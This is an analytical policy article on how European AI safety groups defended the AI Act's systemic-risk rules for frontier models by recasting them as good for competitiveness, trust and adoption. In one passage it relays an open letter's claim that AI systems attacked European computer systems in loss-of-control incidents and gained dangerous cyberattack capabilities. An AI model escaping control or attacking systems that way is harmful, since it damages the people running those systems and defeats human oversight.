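# How European AI safety advocates reframed frontier-risk rules for a competitiveness agenda

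## The EU's frontier model rules and the turn to competitiveness

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, is phasing it in. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A smaller part concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Within that part, the systemic-risk rules place extra duties on providers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, to address the possibility that such a model could cause harm on a very large scale.

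The Act took effect just as priorities in Brussels were changing. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's slow growth, and the next Commission made competitiveness one of its priorities. Officials and lawmakers began to judge digital laws by what they cost European companies. Safety advocates, the organisations and researchers whose main concern is severe harm from frontier models, had supported the systemic-risk rules because they feared a catastrophe. They now had to defend the rules to people with other worries, and many did so by reframing, which meant giving different reasons for the same rules.

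### Two tiers of duties for model providers

The Act mostly sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, and the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels. Practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery, must meet detailed requirements. Systems at the two lower levels have light duties or none.

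A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, and lawmakers dealt with this problem late. Meyers (2025) recounts in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that they added a separate regime for such models during the final negotiations, influenced by the newly released ChatGPT.

The first tier of that regime covers every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 53 of the European Commission's consolidated text requires the provider to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give companies that build products on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first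 two duties, unless their models pose systemic risk.

The second tier is much narrower. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
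- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure behind it.

The second of these duties depends on what "systemic risk" means, and the Act defines it broadly. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale, with a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a question-and-answer document, gives examples from Recital 110 in the Act's explanatory preamble. They include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, unintended problems with controlling an autonomous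 model, and harmful discrimination and disinformation at scale.

The same legal category therefore covers both catastrophic risks and more familiar social harms, and people who explain the rules can choose which to mention. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) illustrated systemic risk with negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, but did not mention weapons or loss of control. The description is accurate, but someone who read only that briefing would have little idea why safety advocates cared so much about these rules.

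### Which models fall under the systemic-risk rules

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer). The law firm Steptoe reports in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* that the AI Office uses 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that figure, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

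The Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability, but allows for cases where the proxy is wrong. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters in the model and the size or quality of its training data. The provider of a model designated in this way can ask for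 a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole law. This power matters because the threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Prović (2025) called the threshold a crude proxy in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief written with Lisa Soder for the think tank Interface. According to the brief, the experts who worked out the detailed rules expected them to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time, but the threshold already covered about 33 models in July 2025. The gap is smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models. Meyers worried that if the Commission can move the threshold, investors cannot be sure which rules will apply to a model they are paying for now.

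### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and leaves most of its key terms open. It does not specify which evaluations are state of the art, or how much mitigation is enough. In EU product law, European standards bodies usually fill such gaps with harmonised standards, which are detailed technical documents. Companies that follow them are presumed compliant. Because these standards take years to write, the AI Act provides for codes of practice that providers can rely on until a standard exists.

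Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models between September 2024 and July 2025, and the AI Office ran the process. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports over 1,000 other contributors, including model providers, small companies, academics, rightsholders, civil society organisations and AI safety experts. They commented in workshops and in writing over four rounds.

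The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to all providers and correspond to Article 53, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers under Article 55. As Prović and Soder describe it, a provider first writes a framework for identifying and handling risks, with risk thresholds defined in advance. It then tests the model at fixed points during development and compares the results with those thresholds. If the risk is too high, the provider must add safeguards or stop. Around the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model. The chapter also covers incident reporting, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief would need to copy the model) and, in some cases, evaluation by outsiders. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already had internal policies of this kind,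 which the Code made more specific and tied to a law.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties under the Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

The drafting of the Code was itself contentious. Meyers argued that, under the Act, model providers and national regulators were supposed to do most of the drafting and the AI Office was to approve the result. Because the Commission gave civil society a large say, Meyers doubted that the Code would find the cheapest way to reach the law's goals. Industry groups complained that the drafts made unrealistic demands, and other critics thought them so prescriptive that companies would tick boxes and ignore the purpose. These complaints were about drafts, since Meyers wrote before the final text appeared. Prović and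 Soder saw the open process as an advantage, because standards bodies allow little public input and their fees can keep smaller organisations out. Prović was an officer at the AI Office, which had organised the process, so this is partly an insider's defence. All three agree that people from outside industry had real influence on the text. That influence made the Code worth protecting for safety advocates, and it gave companies a reason to say that the rules had grown beyond what lawmakers agreed.

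The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers began on 2 August 2026 for new models and begin on 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties started. The AI Office, which alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can demand information, request access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission says it will try technical dialogue with providers first and use these powers when dialogue is not enough.

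### What the Draghi report said

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi for the report in September 2023, and it appeared a year later in two volumes. The first, the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), mainly argues that Europe has fallen behind the United States in productivity and that technology companies largely explain the gap. Excluding the main information and communication technology sectors, EU productivity growth from 2000 to 2019 was roughly equal to that of the US. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. American companies receive 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, compared with 6% for EU companies.

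Draghi gave many reasons for this. European universities and companies turn too little research into products, public research money is spread thinly, and computing power is scarce. Separate national markets make it hard for young companies to grow across the EU, which makes investors less interested. Regulation is also prominent among his reasons. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he objected that many of the laws take a precautionary approach, dictating business practices in advance to avert possible harm.

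Draghi's example was the AI Act's compute threshold, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". This single sentence, which gives no estimate of cost, is the report's most direct criticism of the systemic-risk rules. The complaint is odd, because the threshold exists to catch state-of-the-art models. The surrounding passage is about burdens on young companies, few of which could pay for a training run of that size. The report's first volume expects the next generation of models to cost as much as a billion dollars each to train. Still, the sentence put the threshold on a list of things holding Europe back, in the document that the new Commission would use as its guide.

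The second volume of *The future of European competitiveness* criticizes the AI Act more mildly. Draghi called the ambitions of the Act and of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, "commendable", but wrote that their complexity and overlaps could leave European companies unsure what the law allowed. He also stated more firmly that the EU faces "an unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that promote investment and innovation. The remedies in that passage are simpler and more uniform GDPR rules and the removal of overlaps with the AI Act. Neither passage proposes repealing the duties on frontier models.

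How much weight to give the trade-off depends on how much of Europe's gap comes from regulation, which the report does not estimate. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has argued that regulation cannot be the main cause. Marcelin (2025), in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, another briefing from the Parliament's research service, relays her argument that Europe had very little technology regulation before 2010, when companies such as Google and Meta were founded, and still produced no equivalent. This is good evidence that light regulation is not sufficient for success, but weaker evidence about how much harm a new law does today, since a rule can do harm without being the largest obstacle. Marcelin concluded that simplification alone was unlikely to be enough to boost innovation, and noted that experts often blame the lack of a single digital market and a unified capital market.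 Draghi had blamed both as well, but his criticism of regulation spread fastest in Brussels.

### From the report to a simplification programme

Draghi had recommended appointing a Commission vice-president for simplification and reviewing all existing EU law at the start of each Commission's term. He also wanted the EU to carry out the 25% cut in reporting obligations it had already announced, with cuts of up to 50% for small and medium-sized companies. Under his recommendations, every new proposal would have to pass a stronger "competitiveness test" that measures compliance costs and administrative burden.

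Many of Draghi's recommendations went into von der Leyen's political guidelines and the letters that set each commissioner's tasks, according to the European Commission's page on *The future of European competitiveness*. In January 2025 the Commission turned his analysis into a plan, the Competitiveness Compass. The numerical targets ended up close to Draghi's. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that administrative burdens are to fall by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2029.

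The main instrument is the omnibus, a package that amends several laws at once. An early one proposed exempting some mid-sized companies from keeping certain records under the GDPR. In September 2025 the Commission asked for evidence on digital law, and on 19 November it proposed a digital package that included the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Governments supported the general direction. Poland and then Denmark chaired the meetings of national ministers in 2025, and each made simpler rules a priority.

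Targets like these measure what companies spend on compliance but not the harm a rule may prevent, and preventing harm is nearly all the value of a rule against rare disasters. A ministry or trade association could estimate the hours needed to write a safety report, but nobody had a comparable figure for the benefit of preventing a biological attack. This put safety advocates at a disadvantage whenever the discussion was about burden, and gave them a reason to look for benefits that would count under a competitiveness agenda.

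Companies wanted more than reduced paperwork. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including ASML, Siemens and the French model developer Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. That September, Draghi asked for a narrower pause, on the next stage of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems. According to Euronews (2025), he said that codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities". Within a year he had gone from citing the compute threshold as an example of overcaution to speaking fairly favourably of the document that puts the model rules into practice, though he did not withdraw the earlier criticism. His remark showed that someone could want a lighter AI Act and still leave the frontier rules alone, which was the position safety advocates needed decision-makers to take.

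### What reframing means

Political scientists who study lobbying use "framing" to mean choosing which aspect of an issue to stress. A group reframes an issue when it keeps its demand but stresses a different aspect. In a well-known American case, described in a 2008 book by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and two colleagues, the death penalty debate moved from whether execution is morally wrong to whether courts were sentencing innocent people to death. Opponents still wanted fewer executions, but the newer argument could also persuade people who cared about wrongful convictions and had no moral objection to execution.

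Reframing in this sense isn't necessarily dishonest, because a person can believe both reasons and mention the one the listener shares. It also differs from compromise, in which a group asks for less. But the two can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, and a group that starts by reframing may drift into compromise.

Advocates can defend the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, for example, on grounds of either safety or competitiveness. One might argue that thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and use it to help build a weapon. Another might argue that a European developer should not lose its most valuable asset to a foreign intelligence service. The provider has to do the same work in either case, but the second argument can persuade an official who thinks the first is science fiction.

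## The safety organisations in Brussels and how their message changed

Six nonprofits have been prominent among the safety advocates working on the AI Act: the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, the Centre for Future Generations, Pour Demain, SaferAI and CeSIA. Some of them were already lobbying on powerful models in 2023, when lawmakers were still arguing over whether the Act should cover such models, so we can compare what they wrote then with what they wrote after competitiveness became the priority. The change was uneven. Several economic arguments were in use well before the Draghi report, and the Centre for Future Generations is the clearest case of an organisation asking for less.

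### What the organisations do and who funds them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the richest of the six. It has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from what it calls extreme large-scale risks, and it has staff in the United States and Europe. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Bundestag, 2026), lists about €38.5 million in donations for 2025, almost all of it an unrestricted gift from the Lightcone Foundation. The money pays for FLI's work worldwide, including a campaign on autonomous weapons, so the total is a poor guide to its spending in Brussels. FLI declared no costs or staff time for lobbying in Germany that year, although it named three people who lobby there.

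The Future Society is a much smaller American nonprofit that develops and promotes rules for AI, from laws to company policies. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), which reproduces an entry from the EU Transparency Register, gives its 2023 budget as just under €2 million. Four people worked part-time on EU policy, equivalent to two full-time posts. The largest donor was DALHAP Investments, with €750,000. FLI gave €365,000, or about 18% of the budget, so the two organisations were not fully independent of each other in that period. The entry also records five meetings about the AI Act with commissioners' advisers, three of them in October and November 2023, during the final negotiations.

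The Centre for Future Generations is a think tank with a Dutch foundation and an office in Brussels. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 35 full-time equivalent staff and spending of €7.28 million, of which €5.58 million came from income and the rest from reserves. The foundation's spending rose from €4.8 million in 2024 to €7.1 million in 2025, according to its *Standard form publication requirement*, a filing under Dutch charity rules. Only part of this goes to AI, because the Centre also works on biotechnology, neurotechnology and proposals to cool the climate artificially. Its *Funding principles* names the Dreamery Foundation, which is connected with co-founder Steven Schuurman, and the Tanka Foundation as the sources of its seed money. The Centre does not accept primary funding from governments or companies.

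The other three are more specialised. SaferAI, which Siméon Campos founded, works on risk management. It grades AI developers' safety policies, advises companies, and co-wrote the risk framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, tries to influence the public and political debate in France. Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank that also works on EU policy. At least two of the three receive philanthropic funding. On Manifund, a website where donors publish their grants, one grantmaker assigned SaferAI most of a remaining budget of about $125,000. Also on Manifund, CeSIA reported raising $150,000 for its work on the French debate. These figures cover single grants or projects, not total budgets.

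Industry has far more money for lobbying. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* cites a study by two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which put the digital industry's EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. An exact comparison is impossible because nonprofits have not had to declare a lobbying budget in the EU register since 2021. But the Centre for Future Generations' total spending in 2025, across all four technologies it works on, was about a twentieth of the industry figure. Organisations of this size cannot outspend their opponents, and depend heavily on offering officials useful expertise and arguments.

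### The "long-termist" label

In early 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, described the factions in the talks. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, she divided civil society into three groups:

- "Effective altruists or long-termists", who wanted strong safety measures for frontier models and warned of existential risks.
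- Traditional civil society organisations, such as consumer and human rights groups, which cared more about privacy and fundamental rights in the shorter term.
- Organisations of rightsholders, which wanted strong rules on disclosing the copyrighted material in training data.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. Longtermism, which is influential within the movement, is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

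Caroli did not say which organisations belonged in which group. The six would presumably fall into the first, but none seems to have publicly accepted or rejected the label, and they describe themselves in other terms. Campos calls SaferAI an organisation focused on risk management, and The Future Society says its mission is to align AI through better governance. The Centre for Future Generations comes closest to the label. In its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), it promises to "take a long-term view" and calls itself "cause-neutral", a term effective altruists also use. But the statutory purpose in its Dutch filing begins with ordinary environmental concerns, climate change and biodiversity loss.

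Funding gives the label some support. An older funding page of the Centre for Future Generations lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the American branch of Giving What We Can, one of the charities from which effective altruism grew. But staff don't necessarily share a donor's philosophy, and a person can worry about an AI-assisted biological attack in the next five years without holding any view about the far future.

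The division was also less visible two years earlier. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, noted in December 2023 that groups "across the ideological spectrum" wanted requirements for such models. It named FLI, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the European creative industries. All three of Caroli's groups therefore had members who wanted rules for these models. They differed in what they wanted the rules to prevent, which mattered more once the Code's drafters had to decide how much detail to give each risk.

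### The arguments in 2023 and later

In 2023 most people in the debate used the term "foundation models" for roughly what the AI Act now calls general-purpose AI models. That July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out in *FLI Position Paper* what FLI wanted from the final negotiations. They warned that these systems could make it cheap for non-state groups to develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and that "technical alignment failures" could lead a model to cause unintended harm. They also discussed discrimination, disinformation and threats to elections.

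The paper, published fourteen months before the Draghi report, already contained much of the economic case that advocates would make after it. Brakel and Uuk wrote that investment in computing power, data and talent, rather than regulation, would determine the fate of European AI. Solid rules, they added, could even help European developers "carve out a global brand for trustworthy AI". They expected small European companies to benefit, because the large developers would carry most of the duties and their customers would know more about what they were buying. They also hoped that clear responsibilities would make it easier to switch to European providers later.

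Others were making similar arguments. In November 2023, *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation* (Leicht, 2023) argued that a strong regulatory focus on foundation models would benefit the European economy. Former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, quoted by Stanford CRFM, supported a tiered approach because it would let competitors to the major AI companies emerge without heavy restrictions. These arguments appeared then because Germany, France and Italy had just proposed exempting foundation models from binding rules, apparently to protect the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Competitiveness was therefore the main objection to the rules before they became law, and advocates had answers ready when it was raised again.

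FLI's demands in 2023 went well beyond what the Act now requires. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited outside auditors to certify every general-purpose system before its release, and providers to check who their business customers were and what they used the system for, much as banks must. Article 55 requires neither outside certification nor customer checks. They also wanted the same duties for all general-purpose systems, but lawmakers chose two tiers.

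The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also rejected the three governments' preferred alternative, a code of conduct. Its *Protect the EU AI Act*, published around November 2023, called such codes "mere guidelines" that companies could ignore and predicted that they would do nothing to increase trust. Safety advocates later defended the Code of Practice, which is also voluntary. The positions are compatible because the Code supplements binding duties, whereas the codes proposed in 2023 would have replaced them.

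Recent work by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is harder to compare with these papers. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, from November 2026, Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš asked for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information. They also supported several procedural rules because these contribute to "effective enforcement and legal certainty". A company lawyer could accept that language, but the draft regulation concerned AI systems, not the duties on frontier models, and a paper about time limits and access to files had little reason to discuss biological weapons. The paper is evidence that FLI's work has moved from the drafting of the law to its enforcement, but it only weakly indicates whether FLI's reasons have changed.

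The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) listed dangers including misuse and concentration of power, and proposed three tiers of rules, with duties in proportion to risk. The full set would apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which then had about 10 providers. About 14 providers of less capable models would have fewer duties, and more than 400 providers of generative AI systems fewer still. The argument that the rules would affect only a few firms was therefore part of the design from the beginning. Lawmakers adopted a similar approach, including the use of training compute to separate the tiers.

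Three years later, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the EU's heads of government. The signatories included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the organisations wrote that systemic risk had changed dramatically during 2026. They said that the latest models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous capabilities for cyberattacks, and that AI systems had attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents. They asked for full enforcement of the rules, including fines and removal from the market, and for an international board on AI that Canada had proposed. They also argued that these measures would benefit European companies.

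The letter put danger first and added the economic benefit, which suggests that the competitiveness agenda had not silenced talk of severe harm. The demands did not shrink either. The Future Society wanted strict duties for the most capable models in 2023, and after winning them it wanted the Commission to use its powers. Circumstances had also changed, because by late 2026 advocates could point to incidents, whereas in 2023 they had mostly relied on what future models might do.

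The safety organisations distrusted companies' self-assessment throughout these years. In 2023 FLI wanted outside auditors because it did not trust companies to police themselves. During the Code talks, according to CSIS, the second draft limited the use of external assessors before a model's release to residual cases, while the long-termist organisations still wanted it to be mandatory. The 2026 letter argued that the EU should be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The proposed solution had changed from certification by private auditors to public capacity for checking, which is less of an obstacle to releasing a product.

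The Centre for Future Generations changed its message more. In what appear to be the last months of the negotiations, it called keeping foundation models in the Act "pivotal" and connected the rules with democracy, human rights and a technology "kept in check". After the Parliament approved the Act in 2024, the organisation wanted to go further. In its *Advanced AI*, Daan Juijn warned of widespread cyberattacks and large-scale accidents, and wrote that the Act might not be enough for the next models. Juijn recommended a third tier for "severe systemic risk", with a higher compute threshold. Developers in that tier would have to limit the dangerous capabilities that models form during training and keep hazardous model weights from spreading before release.

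By May 2025 the emphasis had shifted towards the economy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* still discussed catastrophic failures, but stressed their economic effects. It warned that an AI disaster could bring a regulatory backlash and slow the growth of AI in Europe, just as the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had held back nuclear power. The feared event was the same as before, but the reasons for preventing it now included lost growth as well as lost lives.

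The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, which appeared after most major developers had signed the Code, goes further in the same direction. It offers twenty policy options under the headings of competitiveness, digital sovereignty and global governance. One is to streamline EU digital law so as to "retain protections while improving clarity and competitiveness", which the Centre recommended partly because it was politically achievable. Another is to promote the Code of Practice as a global baseline for safety. The options do not include the third tier, although the Centre had previously wanted stricter duties on frontier models.

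This was not necessarily a retreat from safety. *AI Preparedness* asked which policies would be useful in five different futures, and a new tier of regulation might be wasted if AI progress slowed. Two of its six most urgent options are research on AI safety and on protecting models against misuse. The Centre also did not simply choose what was popular, since it put a unified EU capital market among the most urgent options while rating its political chances as low. Still, the Centre's evaluators judged each idea partly on its political tractability. The Centre also describes itself as working like a "back office to policymakers" and prefers projects that are likely to shape political priorities. An organisation that works this way will tend to follow the agenda of the people it advises.

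Some of the apparent change in the organisations' message may come from comparing papers written for different readers. SaferAI's *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), from August 2025, explains the new Code to readers who knew AI safety. It lists the four risks that companies must always manage: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As an example of a risk a company might estimate, it gives the chance that somebody would misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. It explains at length how the Code would improve companies' risk management, but does not present the Code as a way to make Europe more competitive. A briefing for a minister might have been written differently.

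### Work beyond lobbying

Safety organisations also provide information that people on all sides need. FLI runs a website about the AI Act and publishes a newsletter on it every two weeks, written by Uuk, who co-wrote FLI's 2023 position paper. The issue of 24 November 2026 covered meetings of official bodies, a consultation on fundamental rights assessments and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Much of this has no direct connection with catastrophic risk, so the newsletter is useful to readers who don't share FLI's concerns. It also gives FLI some influence over which developments they hear about. The same issue summarised the open letter from The Future Society, an organisation that FLI had helped to fund in 2023.

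The Code talks gave them a more direct way to influence the rules. The Future Society listed the Code among its lobbying targets and published five recommendations on the third draft. SaferAI had published its own framework for managing frontier risks, and Campos said the Code had "largely improved upon" it. He praised the drafting as expert-led and pointed out that very few people understand risk management for frontier AI. This made specialists valuable, and many of them worked at AI safety organisations. The nine experts who led the three working groups on systemic risk included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the research organisation GovAI.

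The same facts worried Caroli. Industry made up only about 20% of the participants, according to CSIS, and she warned that a Code written "against" companies would have no legitimacy. Her concern was reasonable, since companies could refuse to sign. Most of the large developers did sign, although Meta did not.

Some people from this field now hold official positions. Nicolas Moës worked on The Future Society's 2023 proposal, and journalists have quoted him as the organisation's head. By November 2026 he was Vice-Chair of the AI Act's Scientific Panel. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Uuk reports that Moës and Ó hÉigeartaigh met the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November to discuss how the two bodies could work together. The forum represents companies and civil society, and its co-chair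 for non-commercial interests comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group.

These appointments give Moës and Ó hÉigeartaigh an official procedure for raising a concern about a particular model, without first persuading anyone that doing so is good for European competitiveness. The panel can prompt the Commission to put a model under the systemic-risk rules even when it is below the compute threshold. The appointments don't prove that the safety organisations control enforcement, because the panel advises while the Commission decides, and panel members serve as independent experts, not as delegates of former employers.

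## The argument that trust speeds adoption

One economic defence of the frontier rules concerns the companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. It has four steps:

1. European companies are slow to adopt AI.
2. Many of them hold back because they doubt that AI tools are reliable, or fear liability if something goes wrong.
3. Duties on model providers produce evidence that models are reliable.
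4. More companies then adopt AI, and productivity rises.

If all four steps of the argument hold, safeguards bring in customers, and the trade-off Draghi saw between safeguards and investment disappears. But this would only partly address his concern, because he blamed Europe's productivity gap mainly on its technology sector, and faster adoption would mostly help the rest of the economy. That help would be valuable, but it wouldn't by itself give Europe more large technology companies.

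### Evaluators, insurers and the Commission

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) hoped that safety could also become a European industry. In the May 2025 paper that compared AI disasters with nuclear accidents, Johannes Nagel, Marius Lindegaard and Jakob Graabak proposed that the EU help to build an industry of independent companies that test, audit and certify AI models. They pointed out that developers mostly evaluate their own models, and that outside evaluators have a reason to be lenient because they want to keep their access. They therefore wanted enforceable rules to make evaluators independent, and certification standards recognised across Europe. Hospitals, banks and law firms could then rely on a certificate, much as investors rely on audited accounts. These measures would go beyond what the AI Act requires.

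Nagel and colleagues estimated that evaluators could earn about €80 billion a year worldwide by 2030. They assumed evaluation would make up a third of the market for AI assurance, and the forecast they used for that market ranged from €81 billion to €810 billion. The revenue is also an odd measure of benefit, since developers and their customers would pay it. Europe would gain only if certificates led to enough extra use of AI, or if European evaluators sold their services abroad. Financial auditing is also a mixed precedent. The auditor of the German payments company Wirecard approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2020.

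It is hard to say how far trust would increase adoption. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, which supports a public research programme for more reliable models, attributes "higher adoption rates (26% according to Deloitte)" to trustworthy systems. It does not specify which Deloitte study, and the phrase could mean that adoption was 26% higher, 26 percentage points higher or simply 26%.

Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on trustworthy AI, has published a similar figure, though it may not be the one CFG had in mind. Its *AI at a crossroads* surveyed nearly 900 senior leaders in 13 places across the Asia Pacific region and scored each organisation on 12 indicators of internal governance, such as whether it had an AI policy and trained its staff to use AI responsibly. Organisations with good governance had 28% more staff using AI. But the survey did not compare trustworthy models with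 untrustworthy ones, and well-run organisations may be better at both governance and adoption. If CFG's 26% comes from a survey of this kind, it is weak evidence that safer models attract more users, and no evidence about the effect of regulating models.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, applied the trust argument to the Code. Paul Nemitz had recently retired from the European Commission, where he had been a director and principal adviser, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society. In June 2025, weeks before the Code was finished, they urged the Commission not to weaken it to please large American developers. They wrote that a lack of safety, reliability and trust was a core obstacle to AI adoption in Europe, and that leading European industrial companies and the American venture capital firm a16z agreed. They argued that a strong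 Code could therefore bring new growth for model providers. It would also make the risks of general-purpose models insurable by setting a standard of reasonable care.

Nemitz and Oueslati gave the insurance claim only one sentence, but their reasoning is probably as follows. A company is usually negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. With a new technology, nobody knows what a court will think reasonable. The Code gives courts something to compare a developer's conduct with, and before setting a price, an insurer can check whether the developer follows it. They added that large American developers who ignored the Code could face punitive damages in US courts.

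A clear standard would remove one source of uncertainty, but insurers would still have others. They set prices largely from records of past losses, and hardly any exist for disasters caused by frontier models. They also rely on claims arriving separately, but one flaw in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. The argument is more plausible for ordinary losses than for the catastrophes that most concern safety advocates. Nemitz and Oueslati cited no policies or premiums to support it.

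A standard of care for developers also does not settle what a bank or hospital owes to someone harmed by a model's mistake. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission has neglected AI liability since the start of its term. Other members have proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act. A company that hesitates to adopt AI for fear of being sued would probably care more about those provisions than about the Code.

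Technopolis Group, a consultancy that works with the AI Office, gives a different reason to expect faster adoption under the AI Act. It argues that companies that prepare for the rules early can avoid launching a system quickly and then having to pause or rebuild it when concerns about safety, bias or legality emerge. This is plausible for companies that build products for sensitive uses, but it applies less to the providers of the underlying models.

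The trust argument also has support inside the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, made it in a conference speech, according to Uuk's October 2026 summary of a POLITICO report. She acknowledged that the US government opposes international AI rules because it thinks they would hold back innovation, but argued that pro-innovation regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. She also praised the AI Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

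Virkkunen's support is valuable to safety advocates because she also oversees the simplification of digital law, but it is weak evidence that they persuaded her. The Commission was already using the language of trust years earlier, and Slaughter and May's *Studies on AI adoption and checklists for AI trustworthiness* describes a checklist for trustworthy AI that the Commission published in July 2020. Her wording also commits her to little, since she can still decide that a particular rule is not pro-innovation.

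### How widely companies use AI, and what they gain

European AI adoption was low when advocates began to make this argument. In 2023, only 8% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, cited in *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* (Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues, 2025), a market analysis for an association of data and AI organisations. The share rose to 13.5% in 2024 and about 20% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The EU wants three-quarters of businesses to use AI and cloud services by 2030.

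Adoption varies widely by industry and company size. *Making AI work for Europe* (Decastro and Bransden, 2026), a Google-funded study by the research company Ipsos, reports that 62% of information and communication companies used AI in 2025, compared with 17% of manufacturers and about 11% of construction companies. The gap in adoption between large companies and small and medium-sized ones grew from 30 percentage points in 2024 to 38 in 2025. In Ireland, where overall adoption was close to the EU average, the national statistical office (CSO) found that 57.7% of large companies used AI in 2025, compared with 28.6% of medium-sized and 17.2% of small ones.

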